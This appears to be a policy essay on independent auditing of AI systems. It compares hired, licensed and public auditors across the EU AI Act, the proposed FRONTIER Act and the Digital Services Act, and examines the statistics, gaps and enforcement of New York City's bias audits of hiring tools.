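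The study must consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, how experts currently judge safeguards, and what a framework for independent verification organizations would cost. If the commission recommends such a framework, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could manage it. These are the right questions to ask before imposing a mandate, but the budget amendment *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provided only $25,000 for the study, which would not pay for much original research. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) set November 1, 2026 as the deadline for the report.

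The study may not delay regulation for long. Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate* that Cliff Hayes, who introduced the identical House bill, predicted Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. Hayes spoke as a separate legislative commission issued its own recommendations on AI.

### The EU's postponement

The EU set dates for its high-risk rules in 2024, before the standards and national bodies needed to apply them were ready, and both were then late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before many of those rules were due to apply.

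The regulation delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. These sections cover which systems count as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of the companies that supply or use them. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

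According to the recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, compliance had become more burdensome than legislators expected because technical standards and guidance came late, as did national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. The maker of a CV-scoring tool, for example, would have had to declare that the tool met the act's accuracy requirements without an agreed standard for meeting them.

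In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support, with the dates the EU eventually adopted as the latest possible start. The final law kept only the fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points out. Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but the rules won't start sooner if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, legislators will again have to choose between enforcing the rules without them and postponing the rules.

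The delay will also have a lasting effect, because a high-risk system on the market before the new start date is exempt from most of the act unless its design later changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a CV-scoring tool in November 2027, it may keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. The postponement therefore extends this exemption to new Annex III tools released during another sixteen months, although many will lose it when their makers redesign them.

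The regulation also includes a measure to increase the supply of notified bodies. Those that already assess products under certain other EU laws may, under some conditions, assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from July 27, 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products begin, so bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act.

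The EU's experience is good evidence that a legal deadline does not ensure that standards arrive on time. It is weaker evidence about a shortage of auditors, because most Annex III providers will assess their own systems and needed the standards to do so. It also does not show that the standards would have arrived sooner without a deadline.

### Creating demand without a general mandate

Supporters of an immediate mandate raise the main objection to building auditors and methods first, which is that legislatures could put off requiring audits indefinitely. A developer that dislikes audits can call each new standard inadequate, and California's two laws and Virginia's study set no date for a mandate on developers. Meanwhile, people with the right technical skills can take well-paid jobs at developers instead of waiting for an auditing market that may never appear.

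Supporters of building first can reply that registers, pilot audits and public procurement create demand for audits without a general mandate. But a register creates almost no demand by itself, though it could help a hospital or insurer that already wants an audit find and compare auditors.

Pilot audits would do more, because they give auditors practice and show which methods fail. Brundage and colleagues propose grades of confidence called AI Assurance Levels, and they want the leading developers to try audits at higher levels than anyone can yet offer routinely. However, these pilots would be voluntary, and the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to take part.

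Governments could use procurement to create a market for AI audits before requiring audits by law. A government could refuse to buy AI for health care or defence unless an accredited auditor had examined it to a specified standard, and could raise that standard in later contracts. If no competent auditor were available, only those purchases would be delayed.

But some developers do not sell to governments. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products. They therefore treat procurement as a starting point. They describe compulsory audits above a set threshold as more comprehensive, but do not recommend a specific version.

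Illinois has done something similar, with a duty that covers a few large developers and starts after a delay. The main difference is that the Illinois duty starts on a set date, while the FRONTIER Act would wait until the government had licensed an IVO with the capacity to take on the work. The federal approach avoids requiring audits that nobody can perform, but it lets the licensing agency delay the duty by approving no one.

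## The case for public auditors instead of auditors hired by the developer

Supporters of public auditing argue that licences, training and standards do not change who hires the auditor. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid strict firms, and a bigger market gives it a larger number of lenient firms to choose from. California's register of auditors, for instance, lets the developer choose. Supporters therefore want a public body to carry out the audits, or at least to appoint the auditors and control their pay.

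Most of the American laws and bills already forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. This prevents developers from paying more for a favorable result, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants to be hired again the next year.

### Reputation and the paying client

Scholars of financial markets have argued for decades about when a paid auditor can be trusted. They call auditors "gatekeepers", meaning private parties that can stop a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as when an accountant won't certify a company's books. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) applies this theory to firms that check AI systems. In the theory's optimistic version, a gatekeeper gains less from misconduct than its client does and has more to lose. A firm with hundreds of clients depends on its reputation with all of them, so it would be foolish to risk that reputation to help one client.

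Langenbucher also explains why critics think this can fail. Outsiders may be unable to tell when a gatekeeper has done bad work. A firm may value one client's fees more than its wider reputation, especially if it also sells that client consulting. A firm or one of its partners may even profit from being known as accommodating.

All of these conditions look likely in frontier AI. A specialist firm that audits four developers for equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one of them left. A large accounting firm could easily bear the loss of an audit fee, but it may also sell the same developer tax advice and consulting worth far more. Bad work would also be hard to detect. Suppose an auditor approves safeguards that leave a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. There is about a 90% chance that ten years pass without one, so the mistake probably won't damage the auditor's reputation in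 that time.

Lawsuits could supply the missing incentive, but scholars disagree about when gatekeepers such as auditors should be liable. Some would hold them liable only for negligence and add public oversight. Others point to the credit rating agencies' failures before the 2008 financial crisis and want strict liability, perhaps capped, under which a gatekeeper pays even if it was careful. Langenbucher thinks strict liability is wrong for AI gatekeepers. Her proposals would instead improve hired auditors, without replacing them, through accreditation and independence rules like those for the EU's notified bodies, disclosure of testing methods, and a body inside the client resembling a company's audit committee.

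*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, makes a sharper attack on schemes in which the state licenses IVOs and developers choose among them. In a Connecticut pilot, for example, the state may approve up to five IVOs whose certificates would help a company in court. The essay argues that an IVO has a financial reason to be lenient if the company it certifies also selects and pays it. The more a certificate helps in court, the more reason a company has to look for a lenient IVO.

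However, the essay proposes that the law require developers to buy liability insurance, instead of recommending public auditors. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay claims from its own capital, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge risky developers more. This is a good answer to the incentive problem, since independence rules don't make a lenient assessor bear the financial cost of its mistakes. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and few exist for AI catastrophes. A large enough disaster would also bankrupt the insurer, which limits how much it stands to lose. And a developer might insure itself through its own subsidiary unless the law forbade it.

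### Hired auditors under the Digital Services Act

The EU already uses a similar arrangement for online platforms. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. Each company chooses its auditor, which needs no state licence. The auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. These rules are stricter than Illinois's, but the auditor is still paid by the company it audits.

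Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the work. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn and Bing. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, a small AI assurance specialist. A rough ecosystem of auditors formed quickly, mainly because existing firms moved into the field.

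Article 37 lets auditors give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Hired auditors do not always approve what their clients do, and they have given several large platforms negative conclusions on particular duties. After an adverse finding, the act requires the platform to respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and justify any that it does not follow.

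Some auditors gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. The act permits this if the auditor explains why. Auditors may have had good reason not to prejudge an official investigation, but readers of these reports learn nothing about the duties where the regulator had the strongest suspicions. The Commission had to establish the facts itself. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, it fined X €120 million for violations that included failing to give researchers proper access to data.

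The act's vaguest duties resemble those in AI safety laws. Platforms must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, such as harm to elections, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but there is no agreed way to measure whether the platform did enough, and a public auditor would face the same difficulty.

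The negative findings show that hired auditors will criticise a client, but readers cannot tell from them how many problems the auditors missed or chose to overlook, because nobody systematically repeats the audits with a team the platform did not choose.

### What other industries do

Stein and colleagues looked for guidance in nine existing regimes. These cover aircraft, radio-frequency devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products such as rated securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in the power grid and among defence contractors. All are American except the rules for online platforms, which are European.

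Under one proposed procedure for deciding who should audit, a government first assesses how critical the audit is. This depends on the possible harm to outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. If the audit is critical, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. If not, efficiency matters more, and the government should consider who already has the staff, skills and access, and how many audits it will need. It can then match each kind of audit to a suitable auditor.

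Stein and colleagues compared industries by scoring each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high), using rough proxies such as the amount of unfinished standards work for uncertainty and specialists' salaries for rarity of skills. Public bodies are heavily involved in nuclear cybersecurity, which averaged 2.66, and aviation, which averaged 2.43. Private auditors do most of the work in accounting and radio devices, which averaged 1.43. Advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7, a little above accounting, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. The comparison can't settle how dangerous frontier models are, so the case for public auditors depends on one's view of that danger.

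The study also describes who audits in each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Its recommendation depends on established regimes being reasonably well suited to their industries. That is plausible for aviation, which has a good safety record, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that history and politics also shaped these regimes.

Their estimate of the staff a public body would need is "100s" in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. They reached it by scaling other agencies' auditing staff to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

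| Regime | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Accounting | fewer than 30 | fewer than 30 |

The method is crude, since it scales 40 nuclear specialists up to well over a thousand, and its estimate of the number of auditors would double if the industry doubled its sales of the same models. Stein and colleagues call the figures rough approximations. A better guide may be their assumption that gathering evidence about a single threat could take up to a dozen people. Auditing five developers for six threats each would then take up to 360 people if every team worked at once, and fewer if teams moved from one developer to the next. An estimate of hundreds of auditors is therefore plausible, but only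 if a government wants thorough tests of every major developer.

### The FRONTIER Act

A proposal before Congress would give the government much more control over hired auditors than Illinois does, without making them public. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The table of contents in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) shows that the draft also covered subjects far from auditing, such as liquid cooling. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's provisions on IVOs and incident reporting, and a clause that would have restricted state AI laws for three years. On July 23, the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan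 AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

The licence requirement would apply only to IVOs that judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate, not to auditors who check a developer's compliance with its own framework. A company counts as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. An applicant must submit the tests and methods it plans to use and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Under the U.S. House text of the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding that the IVO has lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan or fallen behind the technology. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards,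 unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, argues that this makes competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

The reporting rules also limit what a developer gains by choosing its IVO. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The Under Secretary can see the full version on request. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend the model's development or use. A developer that breaks these rules faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, which are a far more serious threat to a rich company than the Illinois fines.

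Revocation is a strong threat only if the government finds out about bad work. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but the bill does not require any. An Under Secretary with few technical staff might order none and rely on the IVOs' own reports.

The bill also removes most of the pressure from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, not for negligence, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity covers claims over harm from a catastrophic risk, so it might not protect an IVO sued by a developer angry about a critical report. An IVO would therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit from its client than from the public, which seems the wrong way round.

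According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party audits of catastrophic risk. The summary lists Illinois's SB 315 as one of the laws this targets. If passed, the bill could therefore replace the Illinois audit with a stricter federal one for the largest developers, once an IVO was licensed.

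Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers in September that the company supports parts of the bill. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Support from a developer that would have to pay for the audits makes the bill easier to pass, but it is weak evidence that the audits would be strict.

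The bill still had poor prospects that month. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was little consensus in Congress and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

Congress could instead require audits without licensing the auditors, as Illinois has done. The lack of licences would matter most to people who worry about hired auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could remove a lenient IVO from the market by revoking its licence. Without licences, a developer could keep using an auditor that officials distrusted. But small research groups could start work without waiting for approval, and an administration hostile to audits could not block them by refusing licences.

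### The difficulties of a public auditor

Opponents of public auditing doubt that governments can hire the people they need. Developers pay machine learning specialists far more than the civil service does, and government hiring is slow. Stein and colleagues accept that public bodies have inflexible resources, but they think an agency can build expertise when the public cares enough about the issue. They recommend paying for it with a mix of public money and industry fees.

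Aviation, their leading example of public involvement, shows the risk of an agency relying too heavily on the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration lets approved employees of aircraft makers do much of the certification work. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House committee found in 2020 that this delegation had created conflicts of interest and that the agency had overseen Boeing badly. A public AI auditor with too few specialists might depend on developers' staff in the same way, and its official status might give the public more confidence in its audits than they deserved.

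Opponents also worry that a government that audits every frontier model and can stop its release could use an audit to punish a company it dislikes or to obtain private information about its technology. The government is also a customer, and its military and intelligence agencies may want capabilities that the auditors ought to question. Private auditors spread this power more widely. Courts and time limits can also restrain abuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, a final emergency order lapses after 90 days unless the government makes a new finding, and a developer can challenge the order in court.

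The opposite danger, which gets less attention, is that a president who opposes regulation could leave a public auditor without money or a director, and then nobody would do the audits. Hired auditors would keep working as long as the law still required developers to pay them.

### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and repeat audits

A government can make auditors independent of developers without doing the audits itself. It could assign auditors at random from an approved list, or pay them from a common fund of fees collected from developers. It could also have a second team repeat a sample of the audits.

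The best evidence for these measures comes from pollution control. Stein and colleagues cite *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors. Of the 473 factories studied over two years, about half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to recheck some readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

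The ordinary auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. This is unusually strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report, and that companies respond to that change.

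The experiment tested a package of measures, so its results can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the rechecks and the accuracy pay. Rechecking was also simple, because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but two teams can honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Still, much of a compliance audit consists of checking records, and for that part the comparison with Gujarat is quite close.

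Random assignment would be awkward with only a few qualified firms, because an expert in cyberattacks might be assigned an audit about biological weapons, and some firms would have conflicts of interest with particular developers. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool from which a public body appoints firms according to their expertise. The body could still choose at random among firms with the right skills. But they warn that many publicly appointed auditors in other industries have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting.

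Pooled fees are easier to introduce, since the FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend it to cover audits. Political resistance may be harder to overcome. In 2010 the U.S. Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law replaced the board with a study and a possible later rule, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the assignment system.

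Repeat audits would produce the evidence needed to choose among these options. A public body could give a second team the same access the hired auditor had and compare the two sets of findings. If they usually agreed, public oversight of hired auditors would probably be enough. If private teams assigned by the government found serious breaches that hired firms had missed, the case for assignment and pooled fees would be strong. Full public auditing would make the most sense if only government teams found such breaches, perhaps because they could use classified information about weapons.

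Legislators would also need to know whether developers drop auditors who criticise them, and whether public bodies can fill their specialist posts. The FRONTIER Act would provide some of this information by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many licensed IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

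## How narrow decision systems are tested through their inputs and outputs

An audit's methods limit what it can find, whoever chooses the auditor. These methods are most developed for narrow systems such as the CV-scoring tool. American regulators and courts were comparing how employers treated different groups of applicants decades before anyone sold machine learning for hiring, and AI auditors have adopted their calculations.

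Because a hiring tool gives every applicant the same kind of output, an auditor can compare groups without knowing how the tool works. Under US employment law, a hiring practice can be unlawful if it has a disparate impact, meaning it screens out people of one race or sex much more often than others, even if nobody intended it to. To check for this, the auditor has to compare the rates at which the tool screens out each group.

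New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires this comparison. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explained when it adopted the detailed rules that an employer must obtain a yearly outside audit, publish information about it, and notify candidates (DCWP 2023).

New York City's rules define auditor independence fairly strictly. An auditor may not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor (AGORA, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*). But the city does not license auditors or test their competence.

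### An audit step by step

*§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, part of the Rules of the City of New York, sets out the required calculations. The auditor needs records of the score or outcome that the tool gave each applicant, along with the applicant's sex and race or ethnicity. These records must come from real use of the tool ("historical data") unless there are too few for a statistically significant result, in which case the auditor may use other data ("test data").

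Next, the auditor groups the applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The rules use seven racial and ethnic categories, so there are 14 combined groups, such as Asian women. For each group, the auditor calculates the selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moved forward. If a tool only gives scores and leaves the cut-off to the employer, the auditor instead calculates a scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median for all applicants.

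The auditor then calculates the impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The employer publishes a summary, including how many people the auditor had to leave out because their sex or race was unknown.

Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%. Men are the most-selected group, so their impact ratio is 1, and the women's is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67.

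Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls this only a rule of thumb. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 could still defend its tool by showing that it measures something the job requires. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

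Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

### Sampling error and small groups

An impact ratio calculated from a few hundred applicants is partly a matter of luck. If a similar set of people had applied a month later, the tool might have advanced 25 women, or 36. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true ratio in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio. In the example, the standard error of that logarithm is

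√((1 − 0.20)/30 + (1 − 0.30)/60) ≈ 0.196.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.384, and e^0.384 is about 1.47. Dividing the ratio (two thirds) by 1.47 gives the bottom of the interval, about 0.45, and multiplying gives the top, about 0.98. The interval excludes 1, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap between men and women. But it includes 0.8, so the auditor can't be confident that the true ratio is below the four-fifths line.

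| Case | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 of 200 | 30 of 150 | 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.98 |
| Eight more women advanced | 60 of 200 | 38 of 150 | 0.84 | 0.60 to 1.19 |
| Ten times as many applicants | 600 of 2,000 | 300 of 1,500 | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |

With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the whole interval is below 0.8. With the original number of applicants, the ratio would have risen above 0.8 if eight more women had been selected, though the true ratio could easily still be 0.6. A reader who sees only "0.84" would probably think the tool was fine. The city's rules do not require auditors to publish an interval.

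The problem is worse for groups that combine sex with race or ethnicity. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and two of these groups contain four people each. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 1. If one of the three had not scored above the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

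Impact ratios for small groups can be unreliable, so the rules let an auditor leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. However, the exemption depends on the group's share of the data, while reliability depends on the number of people in it. Four men out of 168 applicants make up 2.4%, so the auditor must include their ratio. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough for a useful estimate. The auditor must still report an excluded group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio.

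Comparing every group with the most-selected one also exaggerates the gaps when groups are small. If a tool gives every applicant exactly a 50% chance of selection and there are 14 groups of 12 applicants, the most-selected group will typically have about nine people selected, or 75%, by luck. An ordinary group with six selected then has an impact ratio of 0.67, although the tool treats everyone alike. In older disparate-impact analyses, the analyst chose the protected group before looking at the data. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 auditors and other experts. One auditor said that abandoning this practice sent the test's statistical validity "out the window".

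### Missing, pooled and invented data

Gerchick and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found covered 116 audits of particular tools and positions. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several, the auditor lacked this information for most applicants.

Missing data can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the worked example had also included 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 30 of 200, or 15%, compared with 30% for men, and their impact ratio would be 0.5. If all 50 were women whom the tool advanced, their rate would be 40% and their ratio 1.33. Having ten times as many applicants would not narrow this range if the same proportion did not state their sex.

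When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. The lower figure is more realistic, but people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it, and the auditor cannot check whether they do.

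Some auditors guess missing demographic data. The rules prohibit this, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that others in the field still inferred applicants' race and sex from their names. One described a client that had no data on gender and assumed an even split because about half the national population is male. That assumption makes it impossible to find a real difference between men and women.

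The rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from many employers using the same tool, which can also hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a large employer advances 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, while a small one with a different cut-off advances 100 of 200 men but only 50 of 200 women. The small employer's impact ratio is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.92, and both employers can post the pooled figure. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. They also found that different companies had posted audits with identical results for what seemed to be the same tools.

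Pooling data across employers is reasonable for an employer with few applicants, since its own figures would be mostly noise. It would be better to publish both the pooled figures and the employer's own, with uncertainty intervals.

Test data, which auditors used in 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, can be even worse. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores will produce roughly equal results for every group whatever the tool does, so such an audit provides no information about the tool.

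Even an auditor with good historical data has a lot of freedom in choosing which of it to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the auditor may exclude certain time periods if the report discloses this. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

### What the impact ratio does not measure

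The scoring rate uses the median score as its cut-off, which may not be the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1, which is accurate for the median. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 70 of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.43. An auditor who knew the employer's cut-off could calculate the second ratio in minutes.

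The impact ratio also can't show whether the tool picks good workers. A tool that chose applicants at random would be useless, but its ratio would be close to 1 in a large enough sample. The city's rules do not require a test of whether people with higher scores do the job better. That test would be much harder, because an employer learns how well someone works only after hiring them and never learns how rejected applicants would have done.

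The ratio also doesn't explain why a gap exists. The tool might mark women down for taking career breaks, or fewer of the women who applied might have had a licence that the job requires. An auditor with black-box access to the tool could investigate by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name or in a career break. If the scores differ, the auditor knows which detail caused the difference. Being testable in this way is a major advantage of narrow systems, but Local Law 144 requires only the comparison of group rates.

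Most of these weaknesses are fairly easy to fix, for example by publishing confidence intervals and using the employer's real cut-off. Missing demographic data is a harder problem, since nobody can force applicants to state their race. Still, a city could get much better audits from the same basic method by rewriting its rules on how audits are done, though this would not affect employers that never publish an audit.

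### Employers that decide they are not covered

Under the city's definition, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that describes the score as one factor among several equal ones is not covered by the law. Two companies can therefore use the same tool while only one needs an audit. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls this a loophole and says employers can properly consider themselves exempt if human managers play the main role in the decision.

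Lobbying by AI vendors and large employers helped narrow the definition, according to several people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They searched in October and November 2023, as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and counted 18 employers with an audit report and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

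The students found no posted audit for about 95% of the employers, but Wright and colleagues do not conclude that these employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. It might also have an audit that the students failed to find. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said the law did not apply to them. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

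The audits that employers publish are probably not typical. Almost all of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. Yet auditors told the team's research partners that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study's search began.

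An employer with a poor audit result may be safer withholding it, in breach of Local Law 144, than publishing evidence that could be used against it in a discrimination lawsuit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a lawsuit can cost much more.

Gerchick and colleagues' later and larger collection looks worse, since 53% of its audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each report contains many ratios (about 30 on average in Wright and colleagues' collection), so reports commonly include a low one even if nearly all ratios are high. Small groups will also produce some low figures by chance. Neither collection can show how biased the city's hiring tools are without a count of the unpublished audits.

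### Enforcement

For the first two years, the city did little to find employers that were ignoring the law. It waited for complaints, but applicants rarely know whether a tool ranked them or how much weight the employer gave the tool's score.

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department. City staff had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

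The second comparison is in effect a repeat audit of the regulator, and it suggests that the city lacked either the skill or the time to check even a simple calculation. The Comptroller found that officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Anyone with a checklist could spot many of the likely faults, such as a missing table or an audit more than a year old, so the city did not need rare machine learning specialists for this job.

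The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, then became its commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The department also has a new research and analytics division, which could help with the technical checks its staff previously missed.

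Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but it can't reach employers that have arranged their hiring to fall outside the definition. State legislators have proposed bills to close that gap and let applicants sue the vendors of hiring tools, according to Fisher Phillips. In Illinois, the Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A prohibition gives employers a reason to test their tools and fix any problems they find, whereas New York City only requires employers to publish a number.

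### The audit market that the law created

New York's experience offers some encouragement to supporters of immediate mandates. Employers and auditors were "scrambling to comply" in July 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York City’s AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023), but Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations in the first 16 months. The three busiest, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. None of them is a large accounting firm, unlike most of the auditors that online platforms hired under the EU's Digital Services Act.

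In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a software tool that their firm, Eticas, built to help employers comply. Once an auditor has clean records, the required calculation is routine and takes very little labour, so a shortage of experts was never the main obstacle.

Getting the records was harder because the law places its duties on employers, while vendors usually hold the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles and that the firm had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed. Non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors also made the data harder to obtain. Applying the law directly to vendors would have avoided much of this, but most are probably based outside the city's jurisdiction.

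The larger weakness was demand. Gerchick and colleagues found only 31 organisations that had posted audits, in a city with many thousands of employers, and some of the 31 were vendors with no duty to post. Of the 25 reports from 2023, they found a 2024 successor for only 13. A firm can't build much of a business on a few dozen audits a year. Some of the people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed earned more from advice, such as preparing clients for an audit or helping them comply with other laws. The city's independence rules bar financial interests, but interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor may also advise its client. A few early "audits" were done by another department of the company being audited.

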